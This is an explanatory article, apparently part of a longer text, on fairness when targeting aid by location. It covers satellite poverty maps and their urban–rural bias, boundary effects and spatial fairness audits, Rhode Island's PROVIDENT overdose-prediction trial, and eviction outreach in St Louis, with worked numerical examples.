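California can rank its neighbourhoods because government agencies collect data on all of them. Many poorer countries hold a census only once a decade and survey a small sample of places in between, so officials often don't know which areas are poorest. Satellites photograph every area, and researchers have trained models to predict poverty from the images. Aid programmes in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used such maps to choose areas (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023, *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*).

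### Making the map

1. *Survey.* Interviewers ask households in a sample of places what they own, such as a television or a flush toilet. Researchers turn the answers into a wealth index and average it for each place.
2. *Images.* Software converts the satellite images of each place into a list of numbers that describe visual patterns.
3. *Training.* A model learns which patterns go with high or low wealth in the surveyed places.
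4. *Prediction.* The model estimates wealth everywhere else.
5. *Selection.* The programme ranks places by predicted wealth and serves the poorest until the money runs out.

Roads and buildings are easier to see in satellite images than a family's income. Since towns are richer than villages on average, a model can predict wealth fairly well just by telling the two apart. Suppose a town neighbourhood and a village both have a true wealth of 20 on a scale of 100, and the programme serves places with a predicted wealth below 30. Average wealth is 60 in towns and 30 in villages, and each prediction falls halfway between a place's true wealth and the average for its type. The model then predicts 40 for the town neighbourhood and 25 for the village, so only the village gets aid, and two equally poor places have unequal access to the programme.

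Random errors can shift aid the other way, from villages to towns. Suppose a country has 500 villages and 500 town neighbourhoods, and its 200 poorest places are 180 villages and 20 town neighbourhoods. The programme selects 200 places but finds only half of the poorest ones, 90 villages and 10 town neighbourhoods. If it picks the other 100 at random from the 800 places that are not among the poorest, about 40 will be villages and 60 will be town neighbourhoods. Villages then receive about 130 of the 200 places instead of 180. Real errors are most common near the cutoff, so the shift would probably be smaller. In this example, the poorest villages and the poorest town neighbourhoods had the same 50% chance of aid, so a shift from villages to towns doesn't prove that equally poor places had unequal chances.

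### Ten countries in 2023

Aiken and colleagues tested satellite maps in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country they trained a model on a random three quarters of the surveyed regions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. They then simulated programmes for the poorest 20% of regions nationwide, among urban regions only, and among rural regions only. The table gives the range across the ten countries.

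| Area ranked | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth | Share of the poorest 20% found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71–0.83 | 54–71% |
| Towns only | 0.51–0.74 | 46–65% |
| Countryside only | 0.40–0.82 | 38–73% |

The last column is both recall and precision because the programme selects exactly as many regions as belong to the poorest fifth. Every region it wrongly includes therefore displaces one it should have served. Even the nationwide programmes missed between 29% and 46% of the poorest regions.

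The maps distinguished urban from rural areas better than they ranked places within either. Rankings were less accurate within urban areas than within rural areas in seven countries, and the reverse was true in Colombia, Peru and the United States. A programme that operates only in cities should therefore not rely on a national accuracy figure.

Compared with a selection based on the survey data, the nationwide programme gave rural areas 1 to 5 percentage points too little in eight countries and 2 to 3 points too much in the Philippines and the United States. When the researchers added random errors of the same size to the survey data, rural areas received too little in those two countries as well. The excess rural allocation there must therefore be specific to satellite predictions, probably because the models classified built-up areas as wealthy and missed some of the urban poor.

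The researchers tried two corrections:

- *Matching averages.* They shifted all urban predictions by one amount and all rural predictions by another, so that each group's average matched the surveys. This often brought the allocation closer to the correct one. But it always moved aid towards the countryside, which can make matters worse where the urban poor are already losing out, and in Mexico it created a rural bias that had not existed before.
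- *Separate cutoffs.* They reserved a share of the aid for towns and a share for the countryside, based on where the surveys had found poor regions. This brought the split close to the correct one in all ten countries.

Both corrections depended on reliable records of which regions were urban. When the researchers predicted whether a region was urban from the images too, most of the bias remained.

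Separate cutoffs also do not make the ranking within towns more accurate. Suppose 150 of the 200 poorest regions are rural and 50 are urban, and the programme now aids exactly 150 rural regions and 50 urban ones. If 105 of the rural regions it aids and 25 of the urban ones are truly among the poorest, a poor rural region has a 70% chance of aid and a poor urban region has a 50% chance.

### Newer maps

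Recent models are more accurate, but their errors are still large for individual places. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) uses data from about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries and sequences of satellite images taken over many years. Its model explains 75% of the variation in wealth, close to the best published result. The paper also calculates a range for each neighbourhood, and 90% of these ranges contain the true value. The median range is 28.7 points wide on a 100-point scale. A range that wide, centred on the average neighbourhood, would run from places where people own few durable goods to places where they have televisions and refrigerators.

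With a poverty line of 20, the model's best estimates misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line as above it, and 13% of those above the line as below it. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the share of variation a model explains does not show how large its error is in a particular place.

Pettersson and colleagues propose surveying only those neighbourhoods where the map leaves it uncertain whether they fall below the line. Neighbourhoods almost certainly below it receive aid without a survey, and those almost certainly above it receive none. Officials set a limit on the share of poor neighbourhoods that may miss out, such as 5%. In simulations for 17 countries, this approach delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying every neighbourhood or giving aid to all of them. Many of the surveys were in cities and their outskirts.

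The limit applies to the country as a whole, however. If 80% of poor neighbourhoods are rural, a programme could exclude 2% of them and 17% of poor urban neighbourhoods and still meet the 5% limit. Pettersson and colleagues suggest that separate limits for each group could fix this where there is enough survey data, but they have not tested it.

Adding mobile phone data to satellite data can improve poverty maps. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) combined satellite data with phone records from 2013 for 13,985 small divisions in Sri Lanka. The combined map found 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions, compared with 45% for a ranking by brightness at night. Of the 25 poorest of the country's 331 larger districts, the combined map found 86%, satellite data alone 69% and phone data alone 67%. These figures may be somewhat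 too high because the researchers could not rule out that their image software had used data from the test areas.

Errors were 10.8% higher in divisions whose wealth differed from that of their neighbours, and the pattern was stronger with satellite data alone. A poor settlement beside a rich suburb is therefore at particular risk of a wrong estimate. The measure of poverty is also a problem. The Sri Lankan map predicts an index of household assets, which identifies only 17 of the 25 districts that are poorest by consumption, so even a perfect prediction of the index would miss the other eight.

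### How boundaries change the result

The measured gap between areas also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Fairness*, trace its discovery to 1934 and its name to 1979. They distinguish a zonal effect, where moving the boundaries changes the results, from a scale effect, where changing the size of the areas does.

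Suppose a city has four neighbourhoods with 100 poor households each, and an aid programme reaches the following shares of them:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 20% |
| South | 80% | 20% |

The programme serves 100 of 200 poor households in the northern half of the city and 100 of 200 in the southern half. An auditor who compares these halves finds equal rates of 50%, so equal opportunity seems to hold. If the auditor compares west with east instead, the rates are 80% and 20%, even though the same households receive aid. An agency that wanted to look fair could report only the first comparison.

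Comparing smaller areas can reveal real gaps that larger areas hide, but it can also produce gaps that are due only to chance. If every poor household in a city has the same 50% chance of aid, and an auditor compares blocks with five poor households each, then in about one block in 16 either all five households or none will get aid.

### Audits that use many boundaries

One response is to search many regions and test whether any differs from the rest by more than luck would explain. For each region, *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compares the hypothesis that everyone has the same chance of a good outcome with the hypothesis that the chance differs inside and outside the region. A likelihood ratio measures how much better the second hypothesis fits. In the four-neighbourhood city, the logarithm of this ratio is 0 for the northern half and about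 77 for the western half.

The auditor then shuffles the outcomes among the locations many times and records the largest ratio from each shuffle. If the real data produce a larger ratio than almost all the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. Using the largest ratio each time accounts for the odd results that a search over thousands of regions will always find. In US loan records with a 62% approval rate, one small area in Iowa had five rejections and no approvals. Any five applications have a 0.8% chance of all being rejected, so a few such areas should appear by chance. By contrast, the test found a statistically significant difference in a region in California.

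A significant result doesn't explain why a region differs. If the outcome is aid per resident, the scan tests only for demographic parity. Testing for equal opportunity requires knowing who is poor, which the satellite map was supposed to show. The scan can also raise false alarms when neighbouring places resemble each other for unrelated reasons, although *Scan Statistics Adjusted for Global Spatial Autocorrelation* offers a correction. A scan can find only the regions it tests. In an example from *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, 54% of 52 people get a bad outcome, but in one small area 90% do. A grid of two cells hides this area because the rate in its cell is 57%. Four cells reveal it if they are side by side, but not if they are stacked vertically.

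Another response, from Xie, He and colleagues (2022) in *Fairness by “Where”*, is to calculate how much a model's accuracy varies between areas, repeat this for many grids and average the results. The same calculation works for service rates. In the four-neighbourhood city, the variance is 0 for north and south, 0.09 for west and east, and 0.09 for the four neighbourhoods separately. The average is 0.06, so the measure shows a gap that the north–south comparison alone would miss. Xie and colleagues also use the measure to improve a model that maps crops in California, by giving extra weight in training to areas where its accuracy is low.

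The average is less reliable where people are spread unevenly, because thinly populated areas often have extreme rates by chance. Sacharidis and colleagues built one dataset in which everyone had the same chance of a good outcome and another in which one half of the map had twice as many good outcomes as the other. The average was 0.052 for the fair dataset and 0.043 for the unfair one, which made the unfair one look fairer.

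Both methods assign each person to one place, usually their home. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* instead groups people by the combination of places where they regularly spend time. A lender might approve 40% of applicants who regularly visit a particular place of worship, a discount supermarket and a residential block, but 60% of everyone else. An audit by home address could miss this gap if those applicants live all over the city. The method identifies regular stops in people's movements, sorts them into cells on several grids, and scans combinations of cells for unusual outcomes. It detected unfairness well in thousands of artificial datasets, but it has not been tested comparably on real decisions. It also compares only outcomes, so it cannot show whether the groups differed in need or creditworthiness. To use it, an agency would have to collect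 detailed records of people's movements, and many of the people the agency wants to protect might reasonably refuse to provide them.

### Uncertain population data

Auditing for racial bias requires knowing who lives where, and that is often an estimate too. *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty by repeating its calculation for many plausible versions of the population map. The calculation compares similar people in different places. A pair counts as evidence of unfairness when the person in the area with the larger minority share gets the worse outcome, and it counts for more if the two people are very alike or the areas very different.

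They applied it to car insurance in Chicago, using the prices companies quoted for the same safe driver in different ZIP codes. With a single best estimate of the population map, the unfairness score fell just short of the threshold (p = 0.068). With 500 plausible maps, every score was above the threshold, and the estimated price gap rose from $32 to $59.

Part of that jump may come from the method rather than the insurers. A single best estimate smooths out differences between areas, so the 500 maps contain larger contrasts and tend to produce higher scores even in a fair system, but Jafta and colleagues use the same threshold for both. The method is designed to work without boundaries, but the Chicago data are averages by ZIP code, so the result still depends on postal boundaries. The result shows that prices are associated with minority share after adjusting for risk, but it does not show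 why.

In a separate audit protocol, Jafta and colleagues recalculate the fair benchmark for every population, using the same set of maps for the benchmark and the score. In simulated cities, a threshold borrowed from another population wrongly flagged up to 21% of fair systems, and recalculating the threshold reduced that rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%. But with 800 residents per city, the recalculated audit detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems in the main test, so passing it is weak evidence of fairness. The audit is also not designed to detect neglect of places unrelated to the protected group, such as a remote village with few minority residents.

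### Should location be a protected characteristic?

In a 2026 position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, Saxena and colleagues argue that fairness research should treat location as a concern of its own. Location is linked to race, national origin and income at once, yet developers often treat it as neutral technical data. Deleting location from the data isn't a good solution, because it can also carry legitimate information. For fields with a history of discrimination by place, they recommend considering race and location together, so that similar applicants get similar decisions whatever their race and address.

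They argue that US courts have extended legal protection to characteristics that a person cannot reasonably be expected to change. A poor family's address may be one. Even families with housing vouchers that would cover the rent in a better area often cannot move there, because landlords turn them away. They also rely on disparate impact, which federal agencies must give low priority under the executive order of April 2025.

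Saxena and colleagues agree that software cannot replace housing reform, but they think it can entrench existing inequality between neighbourhoods in the meantime. They also criticise audits that consider location alone, including the one by Sacharidis and colleagues. Using location is not in itself illegal, and making outcomes equal across regions may not help the minority groups that motivated the audit. They want researchers to measure the effect on those groups directly and to report how it changes under several plausible sets of boundaries.

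Governments can't protect location in quite the same way as race when they distribute aid, because they have to consider where people live to reach poor areas. Equal opportunity, with poverty as the measure of need, is a more workable rule.

Saxena and colleagues prefer firm boundaries to gradual ones, even though gradual boundaries would treat people on either side more alike. A low-income family can make sacrifices to live inside a school district with a clear border. If an address gives only an unknown chance of a school place, wealthy families can still buy a home in the middle of the district or pay for a private school, but poorer families cannot tell what they would gain by moving.

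## Overdose prevention in Rhode Island: does sending help to high-risk places change outcomes?

Sending more help to the places with the worst outcomes narrows the gap only if the help works, as in the Los Angeles housing case, where coverage changed outcomes only through the treatment effect. PROVIDENT, a randomised trial in Rhode Island, tested one version of this approach on drug overdoses. A computer model identified the neighbourhoods where deaths were most likely, and researchers showed its predictions to organisations that do street outreach and hand out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

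### Picking a fifth of the neighbourhoods

Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere built the model with the state health department. It covers 809 census block groups, which are neighbourhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and works as follows:

1. *Data.* The researchers collected each neighbourhood's records of overdose deaths, ambulance calls for non-fatal overdoses, and prescriptions for opioid painkillers and addiction treatment. They added census figures and the locations of health and social services.
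2. *Prediction.* Two machine learning methods use the previous six or twelve months of data to predict deaths over the next six months. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two.
3. *Selection.* The 20% of neighbourhoods with the highest predictions go on a priority list, which must include at least one neighbourhood in each of the state's 39 municipalities.

The health department chose 20% because outreach organisations could realistically prioritise that many neighbourhoods. Before the trial, the department and the researchers agreed on a target that the listed neighbourhoods should contain at least 40% of the state's overdose deaths over the following six months. Deaths are hard to predict at this scale. Between 2016 and mid-2020, the median neighbourhood had one death and the worst had 21.

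The table shows the share of deaths that occurred in listed neighbourhoods. The last column uses a ranking by past deaths instead, which approximates what the health department already did.

| Period | Model | Past deaths |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2019 | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| January–June 2020 | 43.3% | 32.1% |
| July–December 2020 | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| January–June 2021 | 45.7% | 36.0% |

The neighbourhoods the model listed had an average of 40.2% of overdose deaths over the first two periods, just above the target, and 44.1% over the next two, which the researchers used to check the model after the trial launched. In those later periods, a listed neighbourhood had on average about three times as many deaths as an unlisted one, but 56% of deaths still happened in unlisted neighbourhoods.

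Other places could probably build a similar list with less data. *Evaluating the predictive performance of different data sources to forecast overdose deaths* (Halifax, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that census data plus one other source, such as ambulance records, met the target on average. But a shorter list would leave out more people. In *Translating predictive analytics for public health practice* (Allen, Neill and colleagues, 2023), models captured 7.5% to 36.4% of deaths when the state could serve 5% to 20% of neighbourhoods.

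### Which neighbourhoods the model favoured

The researchers also checked how the list treated neighbourhoods of different kinds. These are the shares selected over the last two periods in the table above:

| Type of neighbourhood | Model | Past deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, majority non-white | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| Urban, racially mixed | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Urban, majority white | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| Non-urban, high poverty | 32.0% | 30.6% |
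| Non-urban, other | 13.1% | 15.7% |

Compared with ranking by past deaths, the model moved priority from white urban neighbourhoods to mixed and non-white ones. The result for poor neighbourhoods outside the cities is less stable, because there are only about 36 of them and selecting a few more or fewer changes the percentage a lot. In the two earlier periods, the model selected 27.8% of them, while ranking by past deaths would have selected 43.1%.

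This check is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity, because it counts neighbourhoods regardless of how many people in each are at risk. Suppose 200 mostly white neighbourhoods have 20 deaths in total, and the 10 on the priority list account for 3. Another 100 neighbourhoods, mostly non-white, have 50 deaths, and the 52 on the list account for 40. The list then covers 15% of the deaths in the first group and 80% in the second. Selecting fewer mostly white neighbourhoods is reasonable if they have fewer deaths, but in this example the people at risk there are also much less likely to live in a neighbourhood on the list.

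### A guaranteed place for every municipality

The rule of at least one neighbourhood per municipality was meant to give every municipality that received predictions somewhere to act on them. The health department also did not want the trial to direct resources towards a few hard-hit cities. The researchers accept that the rule may be inefficient for the state as a whole.

The loss depends on how many neighbourhoods the rule adds to the list. Suppose 20 towns would otherwise have no neighbourhoods on it, and the rule adds the highest-risk one from each. If these average 0.1 deaths in six months and the neighbourhoods they displace average 0.3, the list covers 4 fewer deaths. If the state has 180 deaths in that time, this is about 2% of the total, a small loss for including every town.

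The rule guarantees each municipality at least one neighbourhood on the list, which favours residents of small ones, because one neighbourhood is a quarter of a town with four but only 1% of a city with 100. It also does little for people at risk in the town's other three neighbourhoods. To guarantee a minimum to each person at risk, a state would have to set it by expected overdoses, which would bring back most of the differences between towns that the rule was meant to reduce.

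### What the trial delivered

The trial ran from November 15, 2021 to August 15, 2024. Researchers randomly assigned the 39 municipalities to two arms and released predictions for about half of them. The arm with predictions had 499 neighbourhoods and the other had 310. Both arms still received the usual overdose statistics and prevention services.

Three non-profit organisations used the predictions through an online map. They received about ten hours of initial training, iPads, and up to $10,000 a year each for attending workshops (Gray, Krieger and colleagues, 2025, *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*). In return, the researchers asked them to log in at least once every six months and assess at least one neighbourhood. Staff also had to agree not to share the map with law enforcement, since police could use it to decide where to make arrests. The trial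 therefore supplied information about where to send help, but the organisations had to find most of the extra help themselves.

The main outcome was the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents, according to Syfrah (2021), a website that republishes trial registrations. It lists April 9, 2026 as the date the results were posted. Brandon Marshall, who led the trial, was scheduled to discuss the findings two weeks later in a webinar, NDARC's *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026). Neither the republished registration nor the webinar's announcement gives an effect on overdoses or a confidence interval, so neither shows whether the predictions worked.

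Any estimate of the effect will need the comparison between arms, because overdose deaths in Rhode Island were falling anyway. They declined for the second year in a row in 2024, according to Ocean State Media's *Rhode Island Overdose Deaths Decline for Second Year in a Row*. But the comparison has a weakness, because the same organisations worked across the state. If they moved an outreach team from a town without predictions to a town with them, and this prevented five overdoses in the second town but allowed five more in the first, the trial would show a difference of ten even though the state's total had not changed.

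### Three ways to get a small effect

The effect on a municipality's overdoses is roughly the product of three numbers:

reduction = share of overdoses in listed neighbourhoods × share of those where services increase × reduction where services increase

Suppose listed neighbourhoods have 44% of overdoses, services increase in half of them, and the extra services prevent a fifth of overdoses there. The total then falls by 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4.4%. With only 39 municipalities, a trial could easily miss an effect of that size. A weak result could come from poor predictions, from services not increasing in the listed neighbourhoods, or from extra services not preventing overdoses.

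*Poor predictions.* The model met its target, so its predictions had some value. But the trial compares them with existing practice, and the list based on past deaths already covered 36% of deaths. If organisations had been following that list perfectly, switching to the model's list would cover about 8 percentage points more. Even if the extra help prevented a fifth of those deaths, total deaths would fall by only 1.6%.

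The model is more useful if the highest-risk neighbourhoods change over time. In *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* (Skinner, Goedel and colleagues, 2025), 7.9% of neighbourhoods were on all six lists the model produced, 18.7% were on several, and 73.4% were rarely or never on one. Since each list contained a fifth of neighbourhoods, about 40% of the places on it were on every list. The researchers see the turnover among the rest as a reason to keep updating the predictions. Some of that turnover may be noise, though, because a small change in predicted risk can move a neighbourhood near the cutoff on or off the list. Organisations that spend months earning the trust of people who use drugs would also struggle to move to a new area every six months.

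*Where help went changed little.* *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention* (Skinner, Neill and colleagues) examined whether the 36 people who used the map paid more attention to high-risk neighbourhoods when they could see the prediction. The model also listed high-risk neighbourhoods in the other arm, but the map hid that list. The table gives the share of high-risk neighbourhoods that anyone clicked on, and the ratio between the arms after adjusting for earlier predictions and clicks, non-fatal overdoses, race, poverty and other differences.

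| Period | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 52.2% | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) |
| 2 | 28.7% | 10.3% | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) |
| 3 | 61.1% | 43.3% | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) |
| 4 | 54.2% | 22.7% | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) |
| 5 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) |

The predictions clearly drew attention in the first and fourth periods, but by the fifth they made no difference. A click also doesn't mean that an outreach worker visited. Users filled in an assessment or a plan for only 84 neighbourhoods during the study, and the researchers did not measure where naloxone or staff went.

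Gray and colleagues held focus groups with 15 staff about six months after the launch. Many were short of time, and several described burnout. Some used the map to find busy spots in unfamiliar areas, and one group was impressed that it had flagged a neighbourhood before overdoses there rose. Others trusted their own experience and their clients more than the map. One outreach worker said "we still go to the same places", but was talking about the health department's older maps of overdose hot spots. The interviews and the decline in clicks make it quite plausible that the predictions did little to change where help went, but only records of services delivered could confirm this.

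Extra naloxone should save lives if it reaches people in time. In *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs*, Zang, Bessey and colleagues (2022) simulated distributing 10,000 more kits a year in Rhode Island. The best strategy gave them to people who inject drugs in the areas with the greatest need, and averted an estimated 25.3% of opioid overdose deaths. That estimate depends on assumptions about who would carry and use the kits.

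A larger trial in several states, the HEALing Communities Study, had less encouraging results. Communities in the intervention arm increased their services, including 256 measures related to medication for opioid addiction, according to NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period*. They had 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 51.7 in the control arm. The adjusted ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.09), so the true effect could be anything from a 24% reduction to a 9% increase. A later analysis, *The effectiveness of the communities that heal intervention*, found 15% fewer non-fatal opioid overdoses in the intervention communities (95% confidence interval 4% to 26%). The added services may therefore have prevented some overdoses, although the trial could not show that they prevented deaths.

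Naloxone may also explain less of the recent national decline in overdose deaths than many people thought. Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use* (2026) reports that naloxone use has not risen relative to the number of overdoses since deaths began to fall in 2023. Something else probably explains much of the decline, though this does not mean that naloxone fails to reverse overdoses.

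PROVIDENT's main outcome combines fatal and non-fatal overdoses, so it is poorly suited to detecting whether naloxone prevents deaths. Suppose a town would have 100 overdoses, 10 of them fatal, and extra naloxone saves three of those 10 people. If an ambulance attends in each case, the count becomes 7 fatal and 93 non-fatal overdoses, still 100 in total. A null result on the combined count would be compatible with a 30% fall in deaths, so deaths need a separate analysis.

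### Whole neighbourhoods or individual homes in St Louis

PROVIDENT chose neighbourhoods and left the organisations to find the people at risk within them. An agency with data on individual buildings can go straight to those with the highest risk. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compares the two approaches for caseworkers who go door to door in St Louis, Missouri, to tell tenants about help with avoiding eviction.

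The study is partly a reply to Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, who argued in 2024 that predicting individual risk is worthwhile only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is high. Their model includes the cost of identifying individuals, but it assumes that travel is free and that an untargeted programme already skips the people who are best off. Neither assumption holds when a caseworker knocks on every door in a street.

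Mashiat and colleagues consider three policies with the same budget:

- *Whole neighbourhoods.* Start with the neighbourhood at greatest risk, visit every property there, and go on to the next until the money runs out.
- *High-risk properties by neighbourhood.* Take the neighbourhoods in order of risk, but visit only the high-risk properties in each.
- *Highest risk first.* Visit the properties with the highest scores, wherever they are.

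Moving between properties in the same neighbourhood costs 1 unit, and moving to another neighbourhood costs between 3 and 50. The measure of success is

RENT = evictions at properties visited under the first policy / evictions at properties visited under a targeted policy

RENT stands for the relative efficiency of non-targeting. A value below 1 means that targeting reaches more tenants who face eviction.

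In the researchers' data for St Louis County, which is separate from the city, 24.7% of high-risk properties and 0.5% of low-risk ones had an eviction over three months. Suppose each neighbourhood has 100 properties, 11 of them high risk, and that each visit costs 1 and reaching a new neighbourhood costs another 10. With a budget of 110, caseworkers can visit every property in one neighbourhood and reach about 3.2 evictions. For 105, they can visit the 55 high-risk properties in five neighbourhoods and reach 13.6, so RENT is about 0.23. If reaching a neighbourhood costs 50, a budget of 150 covers one whole neighbourhood or the high-risk properties in two, and RENT rises to 0.58. RENT reaches 1 if every property in a neighbourhood is high risk, because both policies then visit the same properties.

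St Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States, but its properties at high risk of eviction are widely scattered. To measure the scatter, the researchers started with an imaginary city in which the riskiest properties fill the first neighbourhood, the next riskiest fill the second, and so on. They then shuffled the properties by an amount set by a *dispersion parameter*, from 0 for no shuffling to nearly 1 for an almost random arrangement. Whole-neighbourhood visits did about as well as targeting over much of this range, but far worse near 1. The values that best matched St Louis were between 0.987 and 0.999. At 0.998, a typical property moves several hundred places in the ranking. Neighbourhoods of 100 properties can then still differ greatly in average risk, but even a high-risk one contains many properties where an eviction is unlikely.

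Targeting also did better than whole-neighbourhood visits on the real map, where neighbourhoods vary in size. The one clear exception was in the county, when the budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods cost 50 and caseworkers had to visit the highest-risk properties first. If a visit reduces the chance of eviction by 30%, and the budget would cover every property in three county neighbourhoods, targeting prevents 67 evictions and whole-neighbourhood visits prevent 12. The 30% is an assumption. If visits don't help tenants keep their homes, neither approach prevents any evictions, even though targeting reaches more of the properties where evictions would happen.

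### People in need in low-risk areas

Targeting individual properties helps a tenant in a high-risk building whose neighbourhood is otherwise safe, but how much it helps depends on the order of visits. If caseworkers work through neighbourhoods from highest to lowest risk, they may run out of money before they reach that building. If they visit the buildings with the highest risk scores first, buildings with the same score get the same priority wherever they are. This is closer to equal access per person in need, but it requires more travel.

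Neither policy reaches tenants in buildings with low scores. In the city of St Louis, 7.8% of the 1,434 high-risk properties had an eviction, or about 112. Only 0.8% of the roughly 17,800 low-risk properties had one, but that is about 142 properties. Caseworkers who visited every high-risk property in the city would miss more than half of the evictions. In the county, where the scores separate the two groups much better, they would miss about 14%.

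Reserving visits for low-risk properties would be an inefficient remedy. In the city, caseworkers would have to visit about 125 low-risk properties to reach one eviction, compared with 13 high-risk ones. The same problem limits minimum guarantees like Rhode Island's, which put a service in every town but leave its staff to find the few people there who need it.

A cheaper option is to let people in low-risk areas ask for help, for example through a telephone line for tenants or by ordering naloxone by post. The agency can then send its outreach workers to high-risk places while people elsewhere still have a way to get help. But some people at risk will not know about the service or will be afraid to use it, and, as with New York's fallen trees, residents of some neighbourhoods may ask for help much sooner than residents of others.
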